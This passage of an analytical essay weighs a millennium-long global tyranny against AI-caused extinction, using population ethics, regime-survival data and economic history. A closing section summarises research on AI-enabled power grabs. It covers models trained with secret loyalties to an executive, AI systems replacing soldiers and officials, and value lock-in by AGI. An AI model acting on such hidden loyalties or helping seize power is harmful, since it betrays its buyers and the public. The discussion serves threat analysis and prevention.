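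Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that Bostrom compares ordinary life, a much longer life and death, but leaves out inescapable servitude. In cousin_it's view, nearly getting AI right typically leads to this, because powerful people make the AI obey them and use it to dominate everyone else for ever. Someone replied that masters would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better, although they could still be cruel. The response was that powerful people want to feel dominant whether or not they profit from it. Someone else suggested that Bostrom had deliberately excluded such outcomes as too exotic, and was told that people suffer fates worse than death every day.

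Adding permanent servitude to the model shows how much the omission matters. Let *y* be its probability, and suppose that the servants also live 1,400 years, with each year as bad as *s* ordinary years are good. Building the AI is then worthwhile only if *x* + (1 + *s*)*y* is below about 97%. With a 20% risk of extinction and *s* at 1, it is still worthwhile unless the chance of servitude exceeds about 39%. With *s* at 10, that limit falls to about 7%. The objection is therefore right that the 97% figure holds only if servitude is impossible. How far the figure should fall depends on how likely and how bad servitude would be, and the discussion included no estimate of either.

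### Average views and the background population

On the average view, the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. This seems to greatly weaken arguments based on the number of future people. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the example of a choice between raising the welfare of ten billion people from 1 to 2 and adding new people with welfare 1.5. On the average view, it is better to raise the existing people's welfare, however many new people would be added.

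The view also seems to make tyranny worse than extinction quite easily. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far with an average welfare of 0.5, and a thousand years of tyranny adds 130 billion people with an average of 0.1. A population of eight billion with sixty-year lives would produce roughly that many people. If humanity then dies out, the overall average is about 0.27, whereas extinction before the tyranny would have left it at 0.5. Only a good and fairly long recovery would bring the average back up.

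Tarsney and Thomas argue that this leaves out most of the population. If animals have welfare, they belong in the average, and so do all those that died long ago. Counting only mammals, and only since the extinction of the dinosaurs, they estimate at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ individuals. They call those whom a choice cannot affect the background population. If there are *N* of them with average welfare *c*, adding *n* people with average welfare *w* changes the overall average by

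*n*(*w* − *c*) ÷ (*N* + *n*).

When *N* is far larger than *n*, this is very nearly *n*(*w* − *c*) ÷ *N*, which grows in proportion to the number of people added. The average view then ranks outcomes as a critical-level view would, with *c* as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove this for both the average view and "variable value" views, on which each extra life adds less than the one before.

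The ranking of the two scenarios now depends on how well animals have lived. Tarsney and Thomas think that if most animals were small and died young, their average welfare is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. In that case, the 130 billion people at 0.1 raise the average, so extinction is the worse scenario. If the universe also contains huge and very happy alien civilisations, *c* could be higher than human welfare has ever been, and the average would be higher without any more people, free or unfree.

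One could avoid all this by averaging only over those whom present choices could affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. They also show that two people who hold the same theory and know the same facts could then work against each other just because they act at different times. One could also count simple animals as less than one individual each. If every mammal had the weight of a mouse, about 1/2,875 of a human by number of cortical neurons, the background population would fall to roughly 2 × 10¹⁴. A million-year human future would contain about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ people, which is close enough to the background in size that the approximation would be poor. The result is therefore less secure for very long futures than for the tyranny, which involves far fewer people.

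### Suffering-focused views

Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. The main argument for them builds on the complaint that later happiness does not compensate the woman in the third century. She suffers, whereas nobody suffers from never being born to enjoy that happiness.

On the strongest version, no amount of happiness can offset suffering. The harm of extinction is then the pain of dying and the fear and grief of those who see it coming, while the harm of the tyranny is the suffering of well over a hundred billion people. The tyranny is clearly worse unless everyone dies in extraordinary agony. Recovery after the tyranny makes that outcome worse still, because even a good civilisation would add more illness and bereavement. The same reasoning counts against almost any long future, even a free one.

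Its critics reply that good lives do offset bad ones. People accept pain for the sake of children, work and friends, and most are glad on the whole to have lived. If nothing could offset suffering, it would be better to painlessly end a world where everyone was happy except one person with a toothache. Defenders can answer that none of this entitles anyone to make one person suffer for another's benefit. They also don't have to welcome death by AI. One suffering-focused commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opposed launching superintelligence in a world so badly prepared for it.

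Moderate suffering-focused theories let happiness offset suffering but give suffering more weight. Suppose that a year of misery counts *k* times as much as an equally good year of happiness, that life under the tyranny is as bad as normal life is good, and that humanity has a million years ahead of it. By the formula for lost centuries, if recovery is certain, *k* must be about 1,000 for the tyranny to be as bad as extinction. If the chance of recovery is 90%, a *k* of about 9 is enough. Counting the suffering in normal lives would lower both figures. A person who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, and has some doubt about recovery, could reasonably judge the tyranny worse.

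### Whether a life under tyranny is worth living

Several of these rankings depend on whether life under the tyranny is better or worse than no life. The most obvious test is to ask people who live that way. Outsiders tend to guess badly, and probably too low. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People who answered on their behalf underestimated their reluctance to give up time. If relatives misjudge the lives of patients they know well, philosophers living in comfort may be just as wrong about the lives of people under tyranny.

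A wish to go on living does not prove that a life is good. People stay alive for their children, from religious belief or because they fear death, and someone who would never choose to die might still think it would have been better not to be born. People under a tyranny may also have learned to want little, and may be afraid to complain to a researcher. Another test is to ask which parts of the week a person would skip if she could be unconscious for them without making anyone worse off. If she would skip nearly all of it, her experiences are probably bad on balance, whatever she says about her life as a whole. This test misses anything valuable that is not an experience, such as having raised a family or told the truth at some risk.

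The tyranny as described leaves people with subsistence, marriage, children and some good days, which suggests that many of them would have lives worth living. But the total view counts everyone, including people in the prison camps. If four-fifths of the population have a welfare of 0.3 and the rest are in camps at −2, the average is −0.16. On the total view, that world is worse than an empty one, even though most people in it are glad to be alive. An estimate based on a typical villager would miss this, so judging the tyranny requires knowing how many people it tortures or starves, and for how long.

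### Liberty, projects and the present poor

Some reasons for fearing either outcome have little to do with welfare. People who are well fed and fairly content can still be wronged by rulers they cannot remove or question. If dignity requires a say in how one is governed, the tyranny wrongs everyone who lives under it, about sixteen times as many people as an AI could kill today. The tyranny is then the greater wrong unless killing one person is worse than oppressing sixteen for life. Many people would say it is, and others would refuse to add up wrongs this way. Intention may matter too, since tyrants mean to subjugate people, while the makers of a lethal AI might be guilty of recklessness rather than murder.

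Other reasons favour preventing extinction even if missing future lives are no loss in themselves. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. Extinction would end singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. Hans Jonas thought that humans, as the only beings known to be capable of moral responsibility, must not destroy the possibility of such beings. A tyranny would do less damage of this kind. It could stop free science and honest history for centuries, but people would still sing and tell jokes, and someone could later resume the abandoned work unless the rulers had destroyed its records.

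Duties to people who are poor now do not depend on what happens in the next thousand years. A family that goes hungry because officials steal public money has a claim on those officials, and perhaps on foreigners who profit from the theft. This is a reason to fight political dysfunction even if a worldwide tyranny is very unlikely. It does not show that the tyranny would be worse than extinction, and an AI that killed everyone would also kill that family.

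| Theory | Worse outcome | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Extinction, usually by far | Lives under the tyranny are good on average, or recovery is likely |
| Critical-level view | Either | How good a life must be to improve the world, and how likely recovery is |
| Strict person-affecting view | Extinction, by a modest factor | Lives under the tyranny are worth living, and preventing it would change who is born |
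| Person-affecting view that counts every generation's losses | Tyranny | Later people count as harmed, whoever they turn out to be |
| Average view | Extinction, if animals count | The average welfare of the background population is near zero |
| Strong suffering-focused view | Tyranny | No happiness can offset suffering |
| Liberty and dignity | Either | How many lifetimes of oppression are as grave as one killing |

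## How long tyranny and poverty have lasted

Most of the rankings so far depend on whether the thousand years would end and on what people would build afterwards. The historical evidence on both is mixed. Most twentieth-century totalitarian regimes were short-lived, but ordinary unaccountable government, with most people living close to subsistence, lasted for several thousand years.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

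| Regime | In power | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | 1975–1979 | Vietnamese invasion |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Defeat in war |
| Maoist China | 1949–1976 | Mao's death; milder successors from the same party still rule |
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | Reform by its own leaders; mass killing had largely stopped after Stalin died in 1953 |
| North Korea | Since 1948 | Nothing so far |

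80,000 Hours attributes the fall of such regimes to outside force, internal resistance and gradual change in what the rulers wanted. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked how much anyone could infer from so few cases, and whether the regimes' short lives were "inherent or accidental". If something inherent in totalitarianism makes it fail within a few decades, nobody need worry much about a thousand years of it. But if the regimes were merely unlucky, later dictators could learn from their mistakes. Caplan thought most of the evidence pointed to bad luck.

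Caplan's clearest case is Nazi Germany. Hitler had no serious opponents at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so a more cautious Hitler would probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life. Their governments were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that these systems could have continued, but new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them.

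On this account, succession is the weak point of tyrannies. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinists publish. The colleagues who later removed him stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes, but they grew old, and by 1985 they could hardly find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. They appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, and his moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power after a brief struggle to succeed Mao and privatised farming in all but name.

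Caplan thinks insiders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can shut its borders, as communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. It therefore has to choose between keeping its leaders' faith in the system and keeping up with other economies. A worldwide totalitarian state would not face this choice, since it could stagnate forever without anyone overtaking it. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them would be nearly as safe, although each additional country would raise the chance that one of them liberalised and made the rest look bad.

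Caplan's argument probably understates how hard it was to avoid the Soviet collapse. He says the Politburo need only have considered hard-liners, but future reformers are evidently difficult to identify. Khrushchev had served Stalin for decades, and Stalin, who had people killed on the slightest suspicion, left him alive. Even a small risk at each succession also adds up over time. With reigns of 25 years, a regime needs about forty successions to last a thousand years. If each has a 95% chance of producing another committed totalitarian, the chance of an unbroken run is about 13%. At 99%, it is about 67%. Caplan therefore worries about technology that could reduce this risk to the regime by exposing secret doubters or keeping one ruler alive indefinitely.

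North Korea does not fit well with the other half of his account. Its leaders have lived beside a much richer South Korea for decades and certainly know it, yet the Kim family has passed down power twice without losing its resolve to rule. Chinese protection and nuclear weapons help explain why nobody has invaded, but not why the South's example has had so little effect on the North's leaders.

### What replaces a dictatorship

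Because the thousand-year tyranny can pass from one regime to another, it also matters how often one dictatorship gives way to the next.

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. Iran under the Shah and Iran under the clerics therefore count as two regimes, although no democracy came between them. The handover from Ayatollah Khomeini to Ayatollah Khamenei counts only as a change of leader. The dataset gives each regime's dates, how it fell, how many people died in the transition and what followed.

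Autocratic leaders lasted about seven years on average, and their regimes about twice as long. About 2% of monarchies and about 13% of military regimes fell each year. More than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of all changes of leader led to democracy. Preliminary results suggested that democracy was less likely if the old regime fell violently or had concentrated power in one man. Such men have good reason to try to stay in office, because 69% of them were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing it, compared with 37% of the leaders of dominant-party regimes.

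If we extrapolate from these rates, a thousand-year tyranny looks almost impossible. If regimes last 14 years and slightly under half give way to democracy, a country will wait about thirty years for its first democratic government. At that rate, the chance of waiting a thousand years is less than one in a hundred trillion.

But the same calculation would also rule out most of recorded history. 80,000 Hours reports that V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, classifies every country before 1849 as autocratic because so few people could vote. Post-war failure rates are also poor evidence about a worldwide tyranny, because the dictatorships that Geddes and colleagues studied had rich, free rivals, and their opponents sometimes received foreign money or troops.

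### How long states last

Historians have much longer records for states. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis to measure how a state's risk of ending changed with its age. They studied 324 premodern states from their own dataset and, according to *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, an article republished in the Bangladesh Post, another 291 polities from Seshat, a large historical databank. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, which let a few states survive for millennia. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) points out that a person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years. Scheffer and his colleagues suggest growing inequality, environmental damage and extractive institutions as possible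 reasons for the early rise.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found no ageing at all. The 168 empires in his sample lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution, the pattern that results when the risk of ending is the same every year. On that distribution the chance of lasting a thousand years is

*e*^(−1000/298) ≈ 3.5%.

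Five of the 168 empires (3%) did last that long: Elam in Iran, the Pandyan dynasty of south India, the Roman Empire, the Byzantine Empire and the Republic of Venice.

The two studies disagree about how a state's risk of ending changes over its first two centuries. Neither finds that the risk keeps rising after that, so neither supports the idea that a very old tyranny must be near its end.

The larger difficulty is what counts as the end of a state. Scheffer's group used lifespans that Kemp compiled and describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). The dataset counts the general collapse of a society as an end, but also Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Kemp also left out thirty polities because their dates or their status as states were unclear, including Elam and the Venetian empire, two of Ciliberti's five longest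 survivors.

Emperors ruled China for most of the period from 221 BC to 1912, and a change of dynasty did not give peasants a say in their government. A thousand years is therefore not an unusual time for people to go without any means of removing their rulers. When Caplan posted a summary of his chapter on Econlib (2005), one reader commented that ancient Egypt had lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. Egypt went through civil wars, foreign rulers and some thirty dynasties, but pharaohs kept returning to power, much as the scenario imagines. No premodern state, however, could control its subjects as closely as Stalin did. There are therefore many examples of unaccountable rule lasting a thousand years, but none of totalitarian rule lasting even a hundred.

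A computer simulation of Old World states gives some reason to doubt that a regime without rivals would last for ever. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a state breaks down from within once its elite outgrows the positions available to it. About 30% of the simulated states ended this way, and neighbours annexed the others. The largest empires, which had few rivals able to invade them, all broke down from within. The model assumes this mechanism in every agrarian state, so the result is weak evidence about an industrial one. New states of the same kind also formed after the breakdowns, so the people living in them would have seen little improvement.

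### Poverty before 1800

François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson estimated in 2002 that about 84% of the world's people were extremely poor in 1820. The World Bank, using a somewhat different definition, now puts the share at about a tenth. Evidence for earlier periods is patchy, but most economic historians think ordinary living standards rose very little between the first states, about 5,000 years ago, and 1800. England and the Netherlands began to pull ahead somewhat sooner.

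The usual explanation for why poverty lasted so long comes from Thomas Malthus. A better plough produces more food, so more children survive, and the larger population divides up the same land until the average family is as poor as before. Even a just and competent king could not have prevented this for long. The millennia of poverty are therefore weak evidence that tyranny keeps people poor. Rulers did take much of the surplus, though, and they may have discouraged the inventions that eventually let production grow faster than population.

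The growth that followed is the only known recovery on the scale that the survivor argument requires. It proves that people can escape thousands of years of poverty under rulers they did not choose, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely such an escape is. One escape in five millennia suggests a chance of about 20% per millennium, though a selection effect biases that estimate. Most people who study economic growth have the education and free time to do so because growth happened, and if it had not, hardly anyone would be around to record the failure.

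One can allow for this by assuming that the escape came at some point in the five millennia and considering only its date. If the chance of escape was 20% per millennium, it would most likely have come early, and the probability that it came in the fifth millennium is about 12%. If the chance was tiny, all five millennia are about equally likely, and the probability is nearly 20%. The late date therefore fits a tiny chance slightly better than a 20% chance, but the difference is too small to settle much, and the real chance presumably rose as knowledge accumulated.

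Growth also began in a divided world. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) argues that Europe grew rich because nobody reunited it after the Roman Empire fell. Rulers had to compete, and a thinker or merchant persecuted in one country could move to another. Other historians give more weight to coal or to colonies. If Scheidel is right, the one great recovery from poverty depended on political division, which a worldwide tyranny would abolish. But people who outlived the tyranny might not have to discover growth for themselves. Japan and South Korea caught up within a few generations by copying existing technology, and the survivors could do the same if the rulers had left them the books and the skills.

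### Whether bad government causes poverty

Anyone who wants to help the poor by fighting political dysfunction needs evidence that bad government is a cause of poverty. Rich countries generally have honest courts and secure property, but they may have these because they can afford them.

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies to try to separate the effect of institutions on income from the effect of income on institutions. Where few Europeans died, as in New Zealand, many settled and set up institutions that protected their property. Where disease killed most of them, as in much of West Africa, colonial governments mainly extracted what they could, and the independent states inherited those arrangements. Modern income cannot have caused deaths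 in the nineteenth century, so differences in institutions that follow the old death rates are not simply a result of wealth. The method must assume that the death rates affect income today only through institutions.

A commercial firm rated how well governments protected investors from expropriation, on a scale from 0 to 10. Across 64 former colonies, settler mortality accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in these ratings. An extra point multiplied income per head by about 2.6. Chile scored about two points higher than Nigeria, which on this estimate would make Chile about seven times as rich, though it was actually about eleven times as rich.

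David Albouy objected in 2012 that the death rates for 36 of the 64 countries were borrowed from other countries, often on weak grounds. The figures also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who died at much higher rates. Once he allowed for both problems, the link between mortality and institutions was too weak to support the estimate. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had dropped almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had been inconsistent about which soldiers were on campaign. They also found that their results became stronger when they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates.

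Edward Glaeser and colleagues raised a different objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), one that better mortality data would not answer. Settlers brought schooling and skills as well as laws, and the skills may be what made their colonies rich. The diseases that killed settlers might also keep people poor directly. Acemoglu and his co-authors reasonably replied to this last point that malaria and yellow fever were far less dangerous to local adults, many of whom had acquired immunity.

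Melissa Dell compared neighbouring districts instead of whole countries in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). Under the mita, a system of forced labour that lasted from 1573 to 1812, Spanish officials made villages within a fixed boundary send a seventh of their adult men to the silver and mercury mines. Dell studied stretches of the boundary where the land and people had been much alike on both sides. Households on the mita side now consume about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about six percentage points higher. She traces part of the gap to the scarcity of large estates inside the boundary, where the colonial state discouraged them because they competed for its workers. Outside it, landowners with secure titles pressed for roads. They exploited their labourers too, so the gap Dell found two centuries later is between two harsh systems.

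Economists call work of this kind persistence studies, and it has a common statistical weakness. Neighbouring places resemble one another in many ways, so a map of almost any old event will partly match a map of almost any modern outcome, and tests that treat each place as a separate observation exaggerate the evidence. Morgan Kelly examined 27 of these studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) and replaced the historical variable in each with a random spatial pattern. In most of them, the random pattern often fitted the modern data better than the real history did.

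Defenders can reply that historians know why the mita boundary ran where it did, and that Dell also found the effect at the intermediate steps, in landholding and roads, which would not be expected from a random pattern. Researchers can also use standard errors that allow for the resemblance between neighbours. The reply works fairly well for a carefully chosen boundary, but less well for comparisons between whole countries, which offer few observations and differ in many ways.

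The evidence on democracy itself comes from more recent history. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during a slump, which distorts a simple before-and-after comparison, so they compared countries whose incomes had recently followed similar paths. They also checked the result using regional waves of democratisation, which can push a country towards democracy whatever the state of its own economy. They found that a country that became democratic was about 20% richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, which is about 0.7% of extra growth a year. That is a large benefit for one reform, though much smaller than the gap between Nigeria and Chile.

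### The two Koreas

Until 1945 Korea was a single country under Japanese rule, with one language and culture, and the north had most of the heavy industry. The United States and the Soviet Union then divided it along the 38th parallel. The northern government took over nearly all property, and the southern one left most of it in private hands. A famine in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people in the North, and the Bank of Korea now puts income per head there at roughly one-thirtieth of the South's. Climate and ancient culture cannot explain a gap that large between people who belonged to the same country within living memory.

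The figures are rough because the northern government publishes so little, and the two countries also had different allies and received different amounts of aid. More seriously, the South was itself a dictatorship for most of the time it was growing rich. Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961 and ruled until his assassination in 1979, and South Koreans did not get free presidential elections until 1987. Glaeser and colleagues use the case to argue that poor countries grow through good policies, which dictators sometimes choose, and that better political institutions come later. Acemoglu and his co-authors can answer that institutions still mattered because Park's government protected private firms, but that would mean the growth came from secure property and had little to do with voting.

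Poverty and tyranny can therefore occur separately. A worldwide dictatorship might let most people prosper, in which case *q*, the quality of life during the thousand years, would be higher than the scenario suggests. The Koreas also show how widely recoveries can differ. South Korea went from extreme poverty and military rule to a rich democracy in about two generations, while North Korea started from the same conditions and has become neither rich nor democratic.

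### The recovery probability

Countries have recovered fastest from totalitarian rule when free countries were there to help. Western occupiers oversaw the new institutions of West Germany, and several of the Soviet satellites built lasting democracies while preparing to join the European Union. Elsewhere, the governments that followed were milder but not free. China has remained a one-party state since Mao, Russia was an autocracy again within a couple of decades, and Cambodia has had authoritarian governments for nearly all the years since the Khmer Rouge. Together with the finding that slightly under half of fallen autocracies gave way to democracy, these cases suggest that a country has a roughly even chance of recovering at the first attempt, even in a world that contains democracies.

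The formula for lost centuries sets no deadline for recovery, however, which helps the survivor argument. Suppose that each century after the tyranny brings a 2% chance that a good civilisation emerges, in line with one escape from poverty in the fifty centuries since the first states. The average wait would be fifty centuries, five times as long as the tyranny, but recovery would be practically certain over a million years if nothing else could go wrong. If there is also a 1% chance each century that people die out or fall under an order that never ends, *r* is only about two-thirds, rising to about 95% if that chance is 0.1%. The 2% is a rough guess from history that may be too high because of the selection effect, and there is almost no historical evidence for estimating the other chance.

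Recovery may also be incomplete. Families in the mita districts live far better than their ancestors did in 1812, but they are still poorer than their neighbours. The earlier arithmetic was based on the assumption that a recovered civilisation would be as good as one that had never been through the tyranny. Permanently losing just 1% of the value of each later century would reduce expected value as much as a 1% chance of never recovering. Such lasting effects probably fade, but nobody has been able to track one for a thousand years.

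Caplan's argument implies that *r* would be lower for a tyranny with no neighbours, though the simulated empires suggest that the regime itself would still break down eventually. The historical record is consistent with an *r* of either 50% or 95% for a worldwide tyranny. With neutral lives and a million-year future, extinction is twice as bad as the tyranny if *r* is 50%, and about twenty times as bad if it is 95%.

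## How AI and politics change each other's dangers

Every recorded tyranny has needed many people to run it. If AI could do their work, the past would be a poor guide to how long a tyranny might last and to *r*, the chance of recovering from it. Bad government could also make someone more likely to build an AI that kills everyone. If these effects are large, efforts to reduce one danger also change the other, sometimes for the worse.

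### Ruling without soldiers and officials

A dictator depends on police and clerks as well as soldiers, whom Buterin fears robots will replace. Any of these people may leak his plans or refuse his orders. In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners detained Gorbachev and prepared to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commanders they relied on would not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

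A plot is less likely to be exposed if it needs fewer people. Suppose a coup takes 100 officers and each has a 3% chance of exposing it. The coup has about a 5% chance of staying secret. If software can replace all but five of the officers, that chance rises to 86%.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, published a report in 2025 on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They describe a head of state who replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. They also consider secret loyalties, where a company executive trains a system to serve him while it appears to serve its buyers. After the army had installed it everywhere, he could turn it against the government. A few people might also have sole use of the most capable AI for a time, which would give them the planning and hacking skills of thousands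 of experts.

The proposed remedies are meant to restore the need for other people's consent. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, and outside auditors would search the systems for secret loyalties. Several independent bodies would have access to the most capable models, and armies would buy from more than one supplier.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the report's argument rests on past coups and on what AI may soon be able to do. A sceptic can reply that a coup needs physical force, that generals will not hand their weapons to software they cannot override, and that the defenders will have AI too. 80,000 Hours adds that new technology could make it easier for resistance movements to share information. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could overthrow a major government soon. They are less reassuring about an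 elected president who already commands the army and wants to stay in office, because he can gradually and legally replace people he cannot rely on.

### Preserving a ruler's aims

Even a ruler who no longer needs helpers will eventually die. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-Sung had blood transfusions from young Koreans in the hope of living longer, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on longevity research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI might make such efforts unnecessary, because a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and police and direct it to keep pursuing his aims after his death.

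Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any mental task at least as well as people can. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to run institutions that pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The meaning of a written constitution drifts because each generation reads it differently. Such an institution could instead store a digital mind exactly and consult the original whenever it was unsure what its founder wanted.

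Copying protects the stored mind from decay. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a given piece of data between checks, and the majority version is taken as correct, the data go wrong about three times in a million with three copies and about once in a hundred million with five. The institution could keep copies in distant places and replace any working system whose aims had drifted.

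Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that people have learned how to give an AI the aims they intend. If a dictator's engineers got this wrong, he would have handed his army to an AI with some other purpose. The institution must also have no outside enemy strong enough to destroy it. Past conquerors fell well short of that. 80,000 Hours estimates that the Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people, and communist governments about 33% in the mid-1980s.

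To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime must also keep its yearly risk of falling to about one in ten thousand. The post-war monarchies that Geddes and her colleagues studied had a yearly risk of 2%, nearly two hundred times as high. If AI removed nine-tenths of that risk, a regime would still have only a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years. AI therefore does little to help a dictatorship last that long unless it removes nearly every way the dictator can lose power. A succession of bad regimes could last more easily, but some of the replacements might be better.

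This creates a difficulty for the survivor argument, because the technology that makes a thousand-year tyranny plausible also makes it less likely to end after a thousand years. Suppose that one worldwide tyranny in ten is permanent and that each of the others has a 0.2% chance of falling each year. After a thousand years, nearly all the permanent ones would remain but only 14% of the others, so about 45% of the survivors would be permanent.

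### Populations that nobody needs

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks fear of AI escaping human control has distracted people from the question of who controls those who control AI. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome, which he calls a tail risk. Rulers and owners have always depended on other people's labour, and this gave workers some power over them. Carvalho thinks rich countries built welfare states partly to stave off socialist revolution. If AI and robots did the work and fought the wars, elites would no longer have these reasons to pay for schools or a basic income. They might dismantle democracy and, in the extreme case, see no reason for most people to exist.

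Oil states give some evidence about this, because their governments can also get rich without much work from their citizens. These governments differ a great deal in how they treat their people. Kuwait has used its oil money to pay for free health care and well-paid public jobs, while the ruling family of Equatorial Guinea has left most of its people poor. Neither government has tried to get rid of its people, though, and an elite made enormously rich by AI could support everyone else at very little cost to itself. Carvalho's argument is therefore better as a warning about poverty and lost freedom than as a prediction of mass killing. Even the worst case would not be extinction, because the elite would survive.

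David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped found Britain's AI Safety Institute, argues that the same loss of dependence on people could end in extinction. In an interview in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila asked him how software could take over a world where many poor villages lack basic infrastructure. Krueger answered that whoever does not use AI becomes weaker, and that those who use it most will gain nominal power while the AI makes their decisions. Companies and governments serve human interests partly because they need humans to run them. Once that need is gone, firms might go on producing and trading with one another after everyone has died.

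Krueger admits that nobody knows the details, and Mattila's villages show that a technology can spread slowly even when it would help people. But in this argument the two dangers share a cause, which is that human consent stops being necessary. Laws and institutions that keep it necessary would protect people from a dictator and also slow the drift towards an economy that no human directs.

### Racing

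Competition can make a developer take risks it would rather avoid. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

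Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, which is then its expected score. By letting the leader win it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will therefore hold back only if

*s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader cannot go above a safety level of 0.2 without losing the race, so the probability of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and if enmity is 0.2 or below, it can be completely safe. These gains come entirely from the rivals minding less if the other wins, not from any change in technical skill. Treaties and trustworthy institutions can affect how much they mind.

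The model exaggerates the danger if the first team to finish does not win everything, or if customers avoid companies with bad safety records. It also assumes that teams choose their level of risk knowingly. A government may not know how dangerous its project is, particularly if officials are afraid to report bad news. Soviet reactor designers knew before 1986 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of reactors like those at Chernobyl, but they did not properly warn the operators. A tyranny could mishandle AI in the same way, although it could also stop a project faster than a legislature could if the ruler believed the warning.

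### Weak law in 2026

Many proposals for preventing extinction depend on legislation. Kuperman's *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that only strict, globally enforced rules can prevent AI from killing everyone. Kuperman is much less sure than Yudkowsky that AI will cause extinction, but argues that anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky should also support a political movement, because legislators will not act without one. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. American regulators did not ban chrysotile asbestos, a known carcinogen, until 2024.

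One could answer that AI is different because it also threatens legislators and their families. Kuperman replied that even AI researchers disagree about the danger, and that politicians know less, hear constantly from industry lobbyists and have little fear of losing their jobs to AI. However, the examples are all laws that stalled, so they show that Congress can ignore public opinion but not how often it does. Readers also disputed the proposed remedy of running the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz for president. One reader compared a 10% chance of persuading an ordinary president to sign a treaty with a 1% chance of electing an ideal one. Kuperman thought the two plans would help each other, because politicians would not care until voters clearly did.

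Events in the United States during 2026 support part of this account. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an agreement on AI safety, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as one page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor their models for attempts at hacking and for chemical and biological dangers, and to have internal teams and outside auditors check that the monitoring works. Board committees would review the results. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". In December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire the auditors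 by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

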